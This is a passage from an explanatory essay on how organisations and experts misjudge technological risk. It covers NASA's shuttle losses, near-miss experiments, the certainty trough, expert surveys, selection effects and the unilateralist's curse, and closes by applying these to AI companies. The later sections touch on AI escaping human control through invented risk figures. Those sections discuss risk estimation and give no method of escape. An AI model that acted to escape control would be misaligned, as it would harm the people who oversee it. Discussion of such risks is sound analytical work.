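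This mistake is odd for an organisation accused of focusing on success, because the managers studied only the flights with damage. They also needed to look at the flights without damage, nearly all of which had launched in warm weather. With the full data, they would have seen that Challenger was about to fly in conditions where damage was close to certain, although nobody could have predicted from the chart how severe it would be at 31°F.

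*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing later argued to regulators that the good performance of MCAS, a flight-control system, on the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the 737 MAX airliner. But the tanker's flights had not tested the MAX version, which had key differences that Boeing did not communicate to pilots. That version could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and it did so in two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

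### The foam strikes

Columbia's fault began with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the tiles and NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how staff gradually came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between flights rather than a danger to the crew.

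The largest pieces came from a ramp near the front of the tank. Cameras had recorded the left ramp losing foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last. In October 2002 a piece measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off and damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had classed every earlier loss from the ramp that they knew of as an anomaly, but this time they only asked for a study, then let its deadline slip past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's left wing, and the shuttle broke apart on re-entry.

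Before that flight, NASA knew of four times the ramp had shed foam. Two more turned up in old pictures after the accident. If each loss had the same chance of destroying the shuttle, four harmless ones could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a chance as high as 53%. The programme had flown safely more than 100 times by then, but only a few of those flights had tested this danger.

The O-rings prompted a series of increasingly alarmed memos, but the foam did not. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also notes that NASA grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, over other faults such as damaged wiring. If NASA had simply been too enthusiastic about the shuttle, it should have kept flying despite those faults too. NASA was careful about faults it had classed as dangerous, but it had learned to treat the O-ring and foam problems as routine.

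Feynman compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff judged each flight safe at the time. The board is right about what most of them believed, but Feynman's main argument doesn't depend on hindsight, and anyone at NASA could have made it in 1984. Officials had said that erosion through a third of a ring's radius left a "safety factor of three", because the ring failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor at all, because the engineers designed it not to crack.

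### Three theories of success

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), distinguished three theories of how past successes and failures affect the odds of the next success. In the first, they have no effect, as with coin tosses. In the second, success makes the next success less likely because people grow complacent and cut corners, while failure makes it more likely because people repair things. In the third, success makes the next success more likely because it shows that the people and their machine are competent.

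The first theory is right when everyone already knows the risk and it never changes. The third is right when the risk is fixed but unknown, and the calculations above show how quickly confidence should then grow. The second is right when success changes what people do. Confidence can therefore rise for a sensible reason while the actual danger rises too, and a manager who only counts landings will not notice.

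Starbuck and Milliken argued that successful organisations tend to trim their safety margins. If nothing has gone wrong for years, an expensive precaution starts to look like waste, and someone saves money by reducing it a little. Nothing goes wrong after that either, so they reduce it again. Feynman saw this beginning with the shuttle's flight software, the one part of the shuttle whose safety he admired. An independent team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and had found serious errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

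### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss, an event that ended well only by luck, is ambiguous evidence because it shows both that the system survived and that it nearly didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which of these facts people notice.

In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped a peer review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, and only the outcome differed. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the Sun. In the third, it was lost because it happened to be facing the wrong way. Participants rated the manager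 about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss. Unlike most of the experiments on liking and risk, this one included people who worked with the technology, with NASA staff and contractors taking part alongside students.

In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was very likely, and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on, compared with 13% of those told nothing about earlier storms.

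The drivers who knew about the lucky escapes did not report a lower chance of failure, although a rover that has survived several storms might be tougher than its designers thought. Both groups put the chance at 40%, but those who knew about the escapes were more comfortable with it. If engineers react in the same way, asking them for a probability will not reveal that anything has changed. The comparison with real launches is loose, though, because no lives are at risk when a simulated rover breaks down.

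In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For example, someone whose house comes through a hurricane untouched may skip the next evacuation, but is less likely to do so if a tree narrowly missed the roof. They found this pattern in decisions about household evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience of the hazard.

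The burnt nozzle ring of April 1985 produced both reactions. Boisjoly saw it as a near-disaster and asked for an urgent repair programme. Mulloy also thought it was serious, but after tracing it to a weak leak test, he could treat it as a problem with a solution.

### Learning from failure

People who learn too little from near misses might still learn from outright failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the history of organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. They found that these organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly. This supports the claim in Starbuck and Milliken's second theory that failure prompts repairs, but it doesn't show that success makes a rocket more dangerous.

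Launch records are also limited, like other historical data, because failures are not assigned at random. Some launches fail through bad luck, and the next would have gone better anyway. Some organisations give up after a failure, which leaves the more capable ones in the data.

After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint, and the new joint never caused the loss of a shuttle. The lesson about accepting damage did not last as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that practices such as inadequate concern over unexpected performance had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident.

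Bridge builders may forget over a longer period. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977) examined famous collapses including the Dee bridge in Britain in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. These came 32, 28 and 33 years apart, and two box-girder bridges collapsed during construction 30 years later, in 1970. Sibly and Walker argued that in each case engineers had started cautiously with a new type of bridge and then pushed the design further, until something that had not mattered in earlier versions caused a collapse. Designers of heavy suspension bridges could largely ignore twisting by the wind, for instance, but the deck at Tacoma Narrows was so slender and light that a moderate wind tore it apart.

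Some engineers have concluded from this that a major bridge fails about every 30 years, perhaps because a generation takes that long to retire. Four intervals are far too few to establish a cycle, especially when someone has chosen which collapses to count. The list usually omits the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, whose collapse killed 46 people in 1967, and the Ashtabula railway bridge in Ohio, whose collapse killed more in 1876. The argument about stretching a design doesn't depend on a 30-year cycle. It rests on the engineering history of each bridge, where, as with Challenger's cold launch, a good record came from conditions that no longer applied.

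### How much is success worth?

The absence of disaster is good evidence of safety, though not proof. If a Russian roulette player doesn't know how many chambers are loaded, surviving a turn is some evidence that fewer of them are. Critics of complacency sometimes go too far by denying this. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety "a logically invalid inference", both at NASA and at AI companies.

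A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much a run of successes should lower an estimate of risk. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about a risk, and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, should put the chance of failure on the next trial at 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* successes. That gives 1 in 2 before the first shuttle flight and 1 in 26, or about 4%, after 24 safe flights. By this rule, NASA's record justified much more confidence, but nothing like an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is nearly 4,000 times lower. By contrast, a record of three million flights by one type of airliner without a particular failure is strong evidence against a risk above about one in a million per flight, provided the aircraft and the way airlines use it have stayed much the same.

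A long service record can make a technology seem safer than it is. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had flown for more than 30 years before a fire destroyed one in 2006. The strength of that record as evidence of safety depends on how often the dangerous condition arose and whether anyone would have noticed if it had nearly caused a fire.

Success is also more convincing when problems become rarer and engineers can explain why. According to Feynman, the shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second. Engineers had studied each failure and apparently fixed many of the causes, so the decline was real evidence of improvement. By contrast, O-ring damage became more frequent and nobody fully understood it, though the shuttle landed safely both before and after the increase.

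Suppose a shuttle joint is either sound or weak. In a sound joint, hot gas gets past the first ring on 1% of flights and never causes an accident. In a weak joint, it gets past on 30% of flights, and a tenth of those flights end in disaster. A reviewer who hears only that the shuttle landed safely should become very slightly more confident in the joint, since a safe landing is certain with a sound joint and 97% likely with a weak one. But if the reviewer also hears that gas left soot behind the first ring, they should become much less confident, because a safe landing with soot is 27 times as likely if the joint is weak.

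## Are the people closest to a technology the most confident in it?

People who work closely on a machine see faults that their superiors may never hear about, so they might trust it less. NASA's engineers, for example, gave Feynman higher estimates of the shuttle's risk of failure than its managers did. But people who have spent years on a machine might also trust it more, because they may be the last to notice its faults. Sociologists have argued for both views, and surveys of scientists give some support to each.

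### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie came across this question while writing *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. The missiles steered by inertial guidance, in which onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers track the missile's direction and changes in speed, and a computer uses these measurements to work out its position. An enemy can't jam the system because it uses no outside signal, but this also means that no signal corrects its errors. A tiny error in an instrument, or in the computer's figures for the Earth's gravity, can therefore put a warhead hundreds of metres off target.

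The US Air Force could not test its missiles on their wartime routes. It fired them from California to a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where the gravity field is different. Any estimate of their wartime accuracy therefore relied on calculations as well as test flights.

MacKenzie noticed that trust in these figures was highest among people at a middle distance from the work. The guidance engineers who produced the figures had real doubts, since they had seen instruments malfunction and knew how much judgement went into each number. Officers and officials who were committed to the missile programme, but only used the figures, had the fewest doubts. They received a number without the arguments behind it, and their plans depended on its being right. Doubt was greatest among people who opposed the programme or favoured a rival to it, such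 as supporters of crewed bombers. A graph of doubt against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. MacKenzie (1998) later applied the idea to technologies more widely in *The Certainty Trough*, and called it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology trust it most and those ignorant of it fear it.

His evidence came from interviews with people who had worked on guidance systems, and from documents and public disputes about accuracy. This evidence explains well why particular people had doubts, but he sketched the curve without measuring how much each group doubted. Part of the trough is also nearly true by definition, since someone who voices strong doubts about a missile is unlikely to count as committed to it. The informative finding is that the makers doubted more than the committed users, although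 both groups worked for the programme's success.

MacKenzie studied confidence in performance, not confidence in control. An engineer who doubted that a warhead would land within 200 metres of its target might have fully trusted the locks that prevented an accidental launch. Still, anticipating specific failures requires knowing how instruments go wrong, and it was the makers who knew this.

If other technologies have a certainty trough, it won't show up in a survey that treats the technology community as one group. Suppose 20 makers put the chance of a serious failure at 10%, while 80 managers, investors and promoters put it at 1%. Their average is 2.8%. Outsiders who put it at 3% would seem to agree with the insiders, even though most of the people who decide whether to go ahead would put it at a third of that.

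### Makers who lose their distance

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the assumption that the people who make a technology are the best judges of it. Her *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) draws on fieldwork among climate modellers, including some at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. These modellers build general circulation models, which are computer programs that divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculate how heat, air and water move through it.

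Lahsen found it hard to sort these scientists into makers and users. Many people write the parts of a climate model, so the scientist who wrote its cloud calculations is only a user of the ocean component that someone else wrote. She also found that makers could become too attached to a model to judge it well. Modellers told her that after long hours with a simulated ocean, they could easily forget that it was not the real one.

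Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate research, quotes Lahsen's account of meteorologists at NCAR who wanted to check their colleagues' models against real weather. They complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". Lahsen concluded that users further from a model's development sometimes know of limitations that its makers are "unwilling, and perhaps unable, to countenance". One group of modellers joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with their model. Lahsen thought such jokes might show that modellers recognised the tendency in themselves.

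Sundberg (2006), in *Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?*, found a similar tension in 19 interviews she recorded at Stockholm University's meteorology department in 2003. The modellers held strict principles about testing. One told her that a single dataset a model can't deal with is enough to rule the model out. In practice, they did not reject models this way. When a simulation disagreed with measurements, they often blamed the measurements, which might cover too few places or record details too fine for the model to represent. The experimentalists, who took the measurements, criticised the modellers for simulating things that nobody could check. One said that testing one aspect of a model would require a million aeroplanes in the air at once.

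Some of these excuses may have been sound, since measurements do contain errors. In 2006, climate models predicted that the tropical atmosphere some kilometres up would warm faster than the surface, but measurements showed the reverse. The scientists who reviewed the discrepancy for the US government favoured measurement error as the explanation but called the question open. Climate Audit cited this as an example of modellers trusting their models over the evidence. A comment on the post signed by Isaac Held, a prominent climate modeller, replied that models, simple theory and measurements agreed about how the tropical atmosphere warms during an El Niño, so there was a physical reason to expect the same pattern in the long run. Later corrections to satellite and balloon records narrowed the gap, but in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still found that models overestimated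 the warming high in the tropical atmosphere.

Held also wrote that some modellers oversell their research while others are "overly critical" of it, and that most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. His examples of faults they were working on included simulated El Niños that occurred too often and summer rain in the American Midwest that fell in the afternoon instead of at night. More recently, the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* reported that even people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong.

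MacKenzie and Lahsen could therefore both be right. Finding and fixing faults is part of building a model, so a modeller can list dozens of them without ever asking whether the model was the right tool for the problem. An outsider who doesn't depend on the model may find that easier to ask. But the meteorologists in Colorado also had a motive to complain because they wanted access to the models, and their complaints don't show how often they were right.

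### Experts sorted by field and employer

Unlike fieldwork, surveys can show how common an opinion is, but most group experts by training or employer rather than by closeness to one technology. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly those of nuclear waste. Life scientists tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations, for private laboratories or as business consultants.

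This is weak evidence that working closely with a technology makes people more confident in it. Physicists and engineers build reactors and biologists don't, but a physicist who studies stars works no more closely with nuclear waste than a botanist does. The life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, which suggests that their worries about nuclear waste came at least partly from a broader outlook rather than from knowledge of waste.

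Toxicologists are a better test in one respect, because they all study the same kind of danger. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared members of the US Society of Toxicology with the public. The toxicologists were generally less worried about chemicals, and those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

Toxicologists and the public judge chemical risks differently partly because of a difference in knowledge. Toxicologists are taught that a chemical that kills in large amounts may be harmless in traces, while many laypeople judged a chemical dangerous with little regard for the dose. Knowledge does not explain all disagreement about risk, though, because toxicologists were themselves sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people. If an additive gives rats tumours at a very high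 dose, one toxicologist may expect it to harm people too, while another may think the result is weak evidence about the risk in a normal diet.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive toxicology II*, repeated the survey in Canada and again found toxicologists far less worried than the public. The public doubted the value of animal studies in general but had great confidence in any animal study that found a chemical caused cancer. Many toxicologists did not think such a finding predicted much about people. The toxicologists' technical judgements also varied with their employer, sex and general view of how society should work.

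### People who make nanomaterials and people who test them

Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, comes closest to comparing makers with informed outsiders. Maria Powell's *New risk or old risk, high risk or no risk?* (2007) reports interviews with 20 scientists. The chemists, physicists, materials scientists and engineers who develop new materials generally saw little or no new risk. The toxicologists, epidemiologists and public health scientists who study how those materials affect people and the environment thought there might well be some.

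They disagreed largely about whether nanomaterials are really new. A chemist who thinks of a tiny particle of silver as ordinary silver will expect the usual precautions to work, whereas a toxicologist may wonder whether a particle that small can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. Both are making an assumption about how far past experience applies, as NASA did when it launched in colder weather than before.

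With only 20 interviews, Powell could not estimate how common these views were, but two later studies suggest the same pattern. In Bertoldo and colleagues' *Scientists’ social representations of nanotechnology*, upstream scientists associated the technology with opportunities, while other scientists mentioned both benefits and risks. *Scientists’ Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* describes upstream scientists who downplayed the risks, stressed the innovative potential of their materials and spoke of them with affection. This resembles the link between liking and low perceived risk in the laboratory experiments, though these scientists had expert knowledge and a career at stake. No one tested whether changing their feelings would change their judgement of the risk, so their affection may not have influenced it.

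The same study found that both groups had the same norms for working safely in the laboratory. A scientist who thinks a powder is harmless may still wear gloves and handle it under an extractor hood. People who disagree about a risk may therefore take the same precautions, at least where their profession already has rules for the hazard. Those rules are less likely to help with a danger that no one in the field has met before.

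### When scientists worry more than the public

One survey found nanotechnologists more worried than the public about some dangers. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. They chose the scientists from about 1,000 whose recent nanotechnology papers had at least five citations, so the sample represented the leading researchers in the field.

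The scientists expected more benefits than the public did, including better medical treatments and a cleaner environment. But they were also more likely to agree that nanotechnology might cause pollution and new health problems. More than 30% of the scientists were concerned about human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to a press release quoted in Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). A group can therefore be enthusiastic about a technology and still rate some of its risks higher than outsiders do, which we would not expect if people judged benefits and risks only by how much they liked the technology overall.

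The result is less secure than it looks, because only about 40% of the scientists surveyed replied. If 55% of the worried scientists had replied but only 35% of the others, about 21% of all those contacted would have been worried, almost the same share as the public. There is no evidence that this happened, and the public survey had an even lower response rate. Scheufele and colleagues also did not report the scientists' answers by field, so we can't tell whether the people making new materials were worried, or mainly those who tested them.

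They suggest that the scientists had followed a debate most of the public had missed. British academies had called for more research on the safety of nanomaterials, and American regulators had held hearings. After an environmental group lobbied for regulation of products containing silver nanoparticles, Amazon and another retailer deleted the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Dietram Scheufele told journalists that scientists were saying "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," rather than reporting problems.

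The public worried more than the researchers about all five of the other dangers in the survey. These included job losses, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots, the closest item to loss of control. Stories about tiny robots that copy themselves until they overrun the world had circulated since the 1980s. According to a summary by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), about one in ten members of the public regarded such "nanobots" as a risk, compared with one in 20 researchers. The researchers probably knew that nobody was close to building one. They worried more about the materials they already worked with and less about a machine that did not exist, which is sensible as long as somebody checks from time to time whether one has been built.

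A Swiss survey the same year, reported in *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), found the more usual pattern, in which the public was more concerned than experts. Scheufele and colleagues give its samples as 375 laypeople and 46 experts, and the experts were those the researchers could easily reach. With so few experts, the Swiss survey is weak evidence against the American one. The two may not conflict, since people can be less worried about a technology as a whole but more worried about one of its effects.

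### Why do experts disagree?

Salary is only one possible explanation for industrial toxicologists' confidence. A toxicologist whose employer sells solvents has an interest in finding them safe, but she may also know more than a professor does about how the factory handles them, or she may have joined the company because she already trusted its products. Following the same toxicologists as they change jobs would help to separate these explanations.

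Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that scientists' views varied with their employer whatever their field, so scientific training can't be the only cause. In the Canadian survey, technical judgements varied with worldview as well as employer, so the evidence, such as the results of a rat study, can't fully explain them either. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. Scientists are at those limits in the first years of a new technology, because few people have had the chance to test it.

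People's values can lead them to exaggerate a danger as well as overlook one. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that rising concern about nuclear power among some American elites was partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society. If they were right, a comparison of the nuclear industry with its critics would reflect biases on both sides, and the actual risk could lie between the two groups' estimates or outside them.

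Experts also differ from the public about hazards that nobody built. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. Members of the public who were polled ranked indoor air pollution much lower and put chemical waste at the top. Nobody invents, sells or promotes radon, so enthusiasm for it can't explain the gap. The public may have heard less about radon, or may have been less alarmed by it because no company had released it.

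Differences in age and sex can look like an effect of expertise. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with laypeople and found that social and demographic differences between the groups could account for the results of the more recent ones. For instance, if most of the engineers in a survey are men, and men tend to report less concern about technological hazards, the engineers will seem less worried than the public even if they have learned nothing about the danger from their work.

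### Which group is right?

These gaps don't show which group has judged the danger correctly, and the groups may be answering different questions. The life scientists in Barke and Jenkins-Smith's survey objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented to them. Two scientists could agree that a waste store will probably never kill anyone, yet one could call it risky because people nearby had no say.

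Later evidence can settle some disputes, but often only in part. In 2008, researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused damage resembling that from asbestos. In 2014, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others. These findings support the downstream scientists' view that some nanomaterials might be dangerous, but they don't show that the upstream scientists were wrong about the materials they worked with or had ignored evidence available in 2007.

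A fairer test would be to ask makers, committed users and informed outsiders to predict the same events and then compare their answers with what happened, as analysts did with the 1975 reactor study. Scheufele and colleagues asked whether people agreed that nanotechnology might cause new health problems, a claim that no later event could prove false. If they had asked how many workers would fall ill from nanomaterials within ten years, they could have scored both the scientists' and the public's answers. AI researchers do give probabilities in surveys, but many of the events in question lie decades ahead.

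## Who joins a technology community, and who leaves?

When a toxicologist joins a solvent maker because she already trusts its products, the average confidence of its staff rises, even though she hasn't changed her mind. The same happens when a worried colleague resigns. These selection effects don't require anyone to make an error of judgement, so they are easy to mistake for the effects of enthusiasm or past success. At AI companies, selection can also lower average confidence, because some people joined out of fear of the technology.

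### People who fit in

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places where they expect to fit in, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. For example, a cautious engineer might never apply to a rocket company that advertises for risk-takers. If she did, an interviewer might dislike her questions about aborted launches, and if she got the job anyway, she might resign within a year. Schneider thought this uniformity would make organisations slow to respond to change.

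Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the idea that people in the same organisation have similar personalities. They studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations. A later European study, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, reports that the employer accounted for 24% of the variation in the American data, or 16% after allowing for industry, so most of the variation was among people with the same employer. The European study, which covered 2,745 managers, also found differences between organisations, but managers' personalities were less similar within organisations than within countries.

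Both studies used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which many psychologists distrust, and neither measured people's views about danger. Extroverts who work at the same company could still disagree about whether its reactor is safe.

There is less evidence that people choose employers who resemble them. In *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), students watched staged interviews with two companies, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded collective effort, and then accepted a job offer from one of them. Of the 14 psychological needs the researchers had measured, such as the needs for order and for autonomy, only the need for achievement differed between the students who chose each company.

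Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. They tended to share the values of people in the kind of work they wanted, but once he allowed for this, their values were no closer to those of the companies they had applied to. He concluded that people choose a type of work rather than a company. This counts against Schneider's account of companies, but it suggests that selection might be stronger in a technology community as a whole. Someone who distrusts nuclear power probably rules out nuclear engineering at university, before choosing an employer, so she never appears in a survey of nuclear engineers.

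The evidence on who leaves is mixed. Billsberry describes a study of 93 top management teams at American banks, in which executives who differed most from their colleagues in traits such as age and education were more likely to leave. Another study, of four British organisations, found no sign that departures made the managers who remained more alike.

### Betting on one's own skill

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's 1999 experiment tested whether contests of skill attract people who overrate themselves. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes its design. In each round, every participant had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The successful entrants shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and everyone else who entered lost $10. In a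 market with room for two, seven entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers' combined loss of $50 matched the winners' gains, and eight would lose money.

The experimenters ranked the entrants at random in half the rounds and by skill in the other half. In most sessions, skill meant the score on a quiz about sport and current events. Participants did not learn their rank until the end.

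More people entered when rank depended on skill, and entry was highest when volunteers had known in advance that skill would matter. Participants also predicted how many others would enter, and their predictions suggested that they expected too many entrants but thought other people would be the losers. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. For example, a trivia fan who volunteers for a quiz may remember that she knows more than most people but forget that the other volunteers are trivia fans too.

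Camerer and Lovallo's result has not held up well. Only men took part in six of their eight sessions. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence of overconfident entry. People who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered less often than others, largely because the women among them did worse on the quiz and sensibly stayed out. A further experiment, which used sums instead of trivia, found no effect of skill or volunteering on entry. Most technology founders are men, like most of Camerer and Lovallo's participants, but these results are thin evidence that founders overrate themselves.

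### The most optimistic team decides

Even a field with no overconfident people can act as though it were overconfident. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) consider several parties who each want to do what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Each estimates the value of acting and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If acting would do harm, most of them may see this, but the action still happens if just one party overestimates its value and goes ahead. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake.

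One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but didn't, and their restraint made no difference once one landowner expected "little harm".

In their model, each party's estimate is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* parties goes ahead with a harmful project (*V* < 0) is

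*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One party alone would go ahead 16% of the time. At least one would go ahead 58% of the time if there were five parties, and 97% of the time if there were 20.

The same thing happens to estimates of danger. In an invented example, a new technology has a 10% chance of escaping control, and five teams estimate this risk separately. Their errors are on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 10% becomes −2.20. The errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of teams would put the risk between 4% and 23%.

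The lowest of five such errors averages −1.16, which gives log-odds of −3.36, or a risk of about 3.4%. With 20 teams, the lowest error averages −1.87 and the lowest estimate is typically near 1.7%. If each team goes ahead when it thinks the risk is below 5%, the number of teams greatly affects whether any team goes ahead.

| Number of teams | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one team goes ahead | Chance of going ahead if they pool their estimates |
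|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 72% | 5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 99% | Under 0.1% |

Nobody in the example is biased, but the team that went ahead sincerely holds an estimate far below the true risk. Someone who met only that team might blame its enthusiasm for the low estimate.

The last column shows what happens if the teams average their estimates on the log-odds scale and all act on the result. Their errors largely cancel, so the group seldom goes ahead. This works only if the errors are independent. If all five teams rely on the same safety test and it misses a fault, they will all be too confident, and averaging won't help. When half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the chance that the pooled estimate falls below 5% rises from 5% to about 17%.

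Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information may be expensive or dangerous, and that well-informed people often still disagree. Instead of sharing information, each team can allow for its decision mattering most when it is the most optimistic team. In the invented example, five teams that could not communicate would each have to hold off unless their own estimate was below about 2%. This would bring the chance of any team going ahead back down to 23%.

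Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If any of the five teams could veto the project, the most worried team would decide, and its risk estimate would typically be near 26%. That team's overestimate could then block a technology with only a 3% risk.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should lean towards what the group would choose. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, objects that history does not clearly support this advice, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Some people who ignored a consensus were right to do so.

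The model only partly fits AI. Several companies can develop advanced systems without each other's permission, but they also want to make money, so their decisions don't depend only on the common good. Their researchers read much of the same research, which makes the companies' errors less independent than in the example. The model also assumes the result will be the same whoever acts, which some founders of AI companies deny.

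### Joining out of fear

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which calls its work a calculated bet. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

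The argument that careful people should help build a risky technology assumes that someone will build it soon whatever any one company does, and that the danger depends on who builds it. If both are true, a worried engineer who refuses to take part leaves the work to people who worry less. By joining, she can study the most capable systems directly, and her company may set safety standards that its rivals copy. She can therefore believe that AI might escape human control and still choose to build it without contradicting herself.

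Critics reply that another careful company is also another competitor, which may push everyone to move faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of losing control is 20% if a careless company develops the technology first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, its entry reduces the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by half, to 30% and 15%, the overall risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these figures, entry increases the overall risk if it raises both risks by more than a third. Nobody has measured this effect for real AI companies.

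Reference group neglect would weaken the argument further, because a founder who plans to be more careful than the average AI company may overlook that rival companies were founded for the same reason. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, made a similar decision in the Second World War. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Rotblat foresaw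 how destructive the weapon would be but, by his own later judgement, misjudged what other people would do. The argument that careful people should help build a dangerous technology also depends on predicting what others will do.

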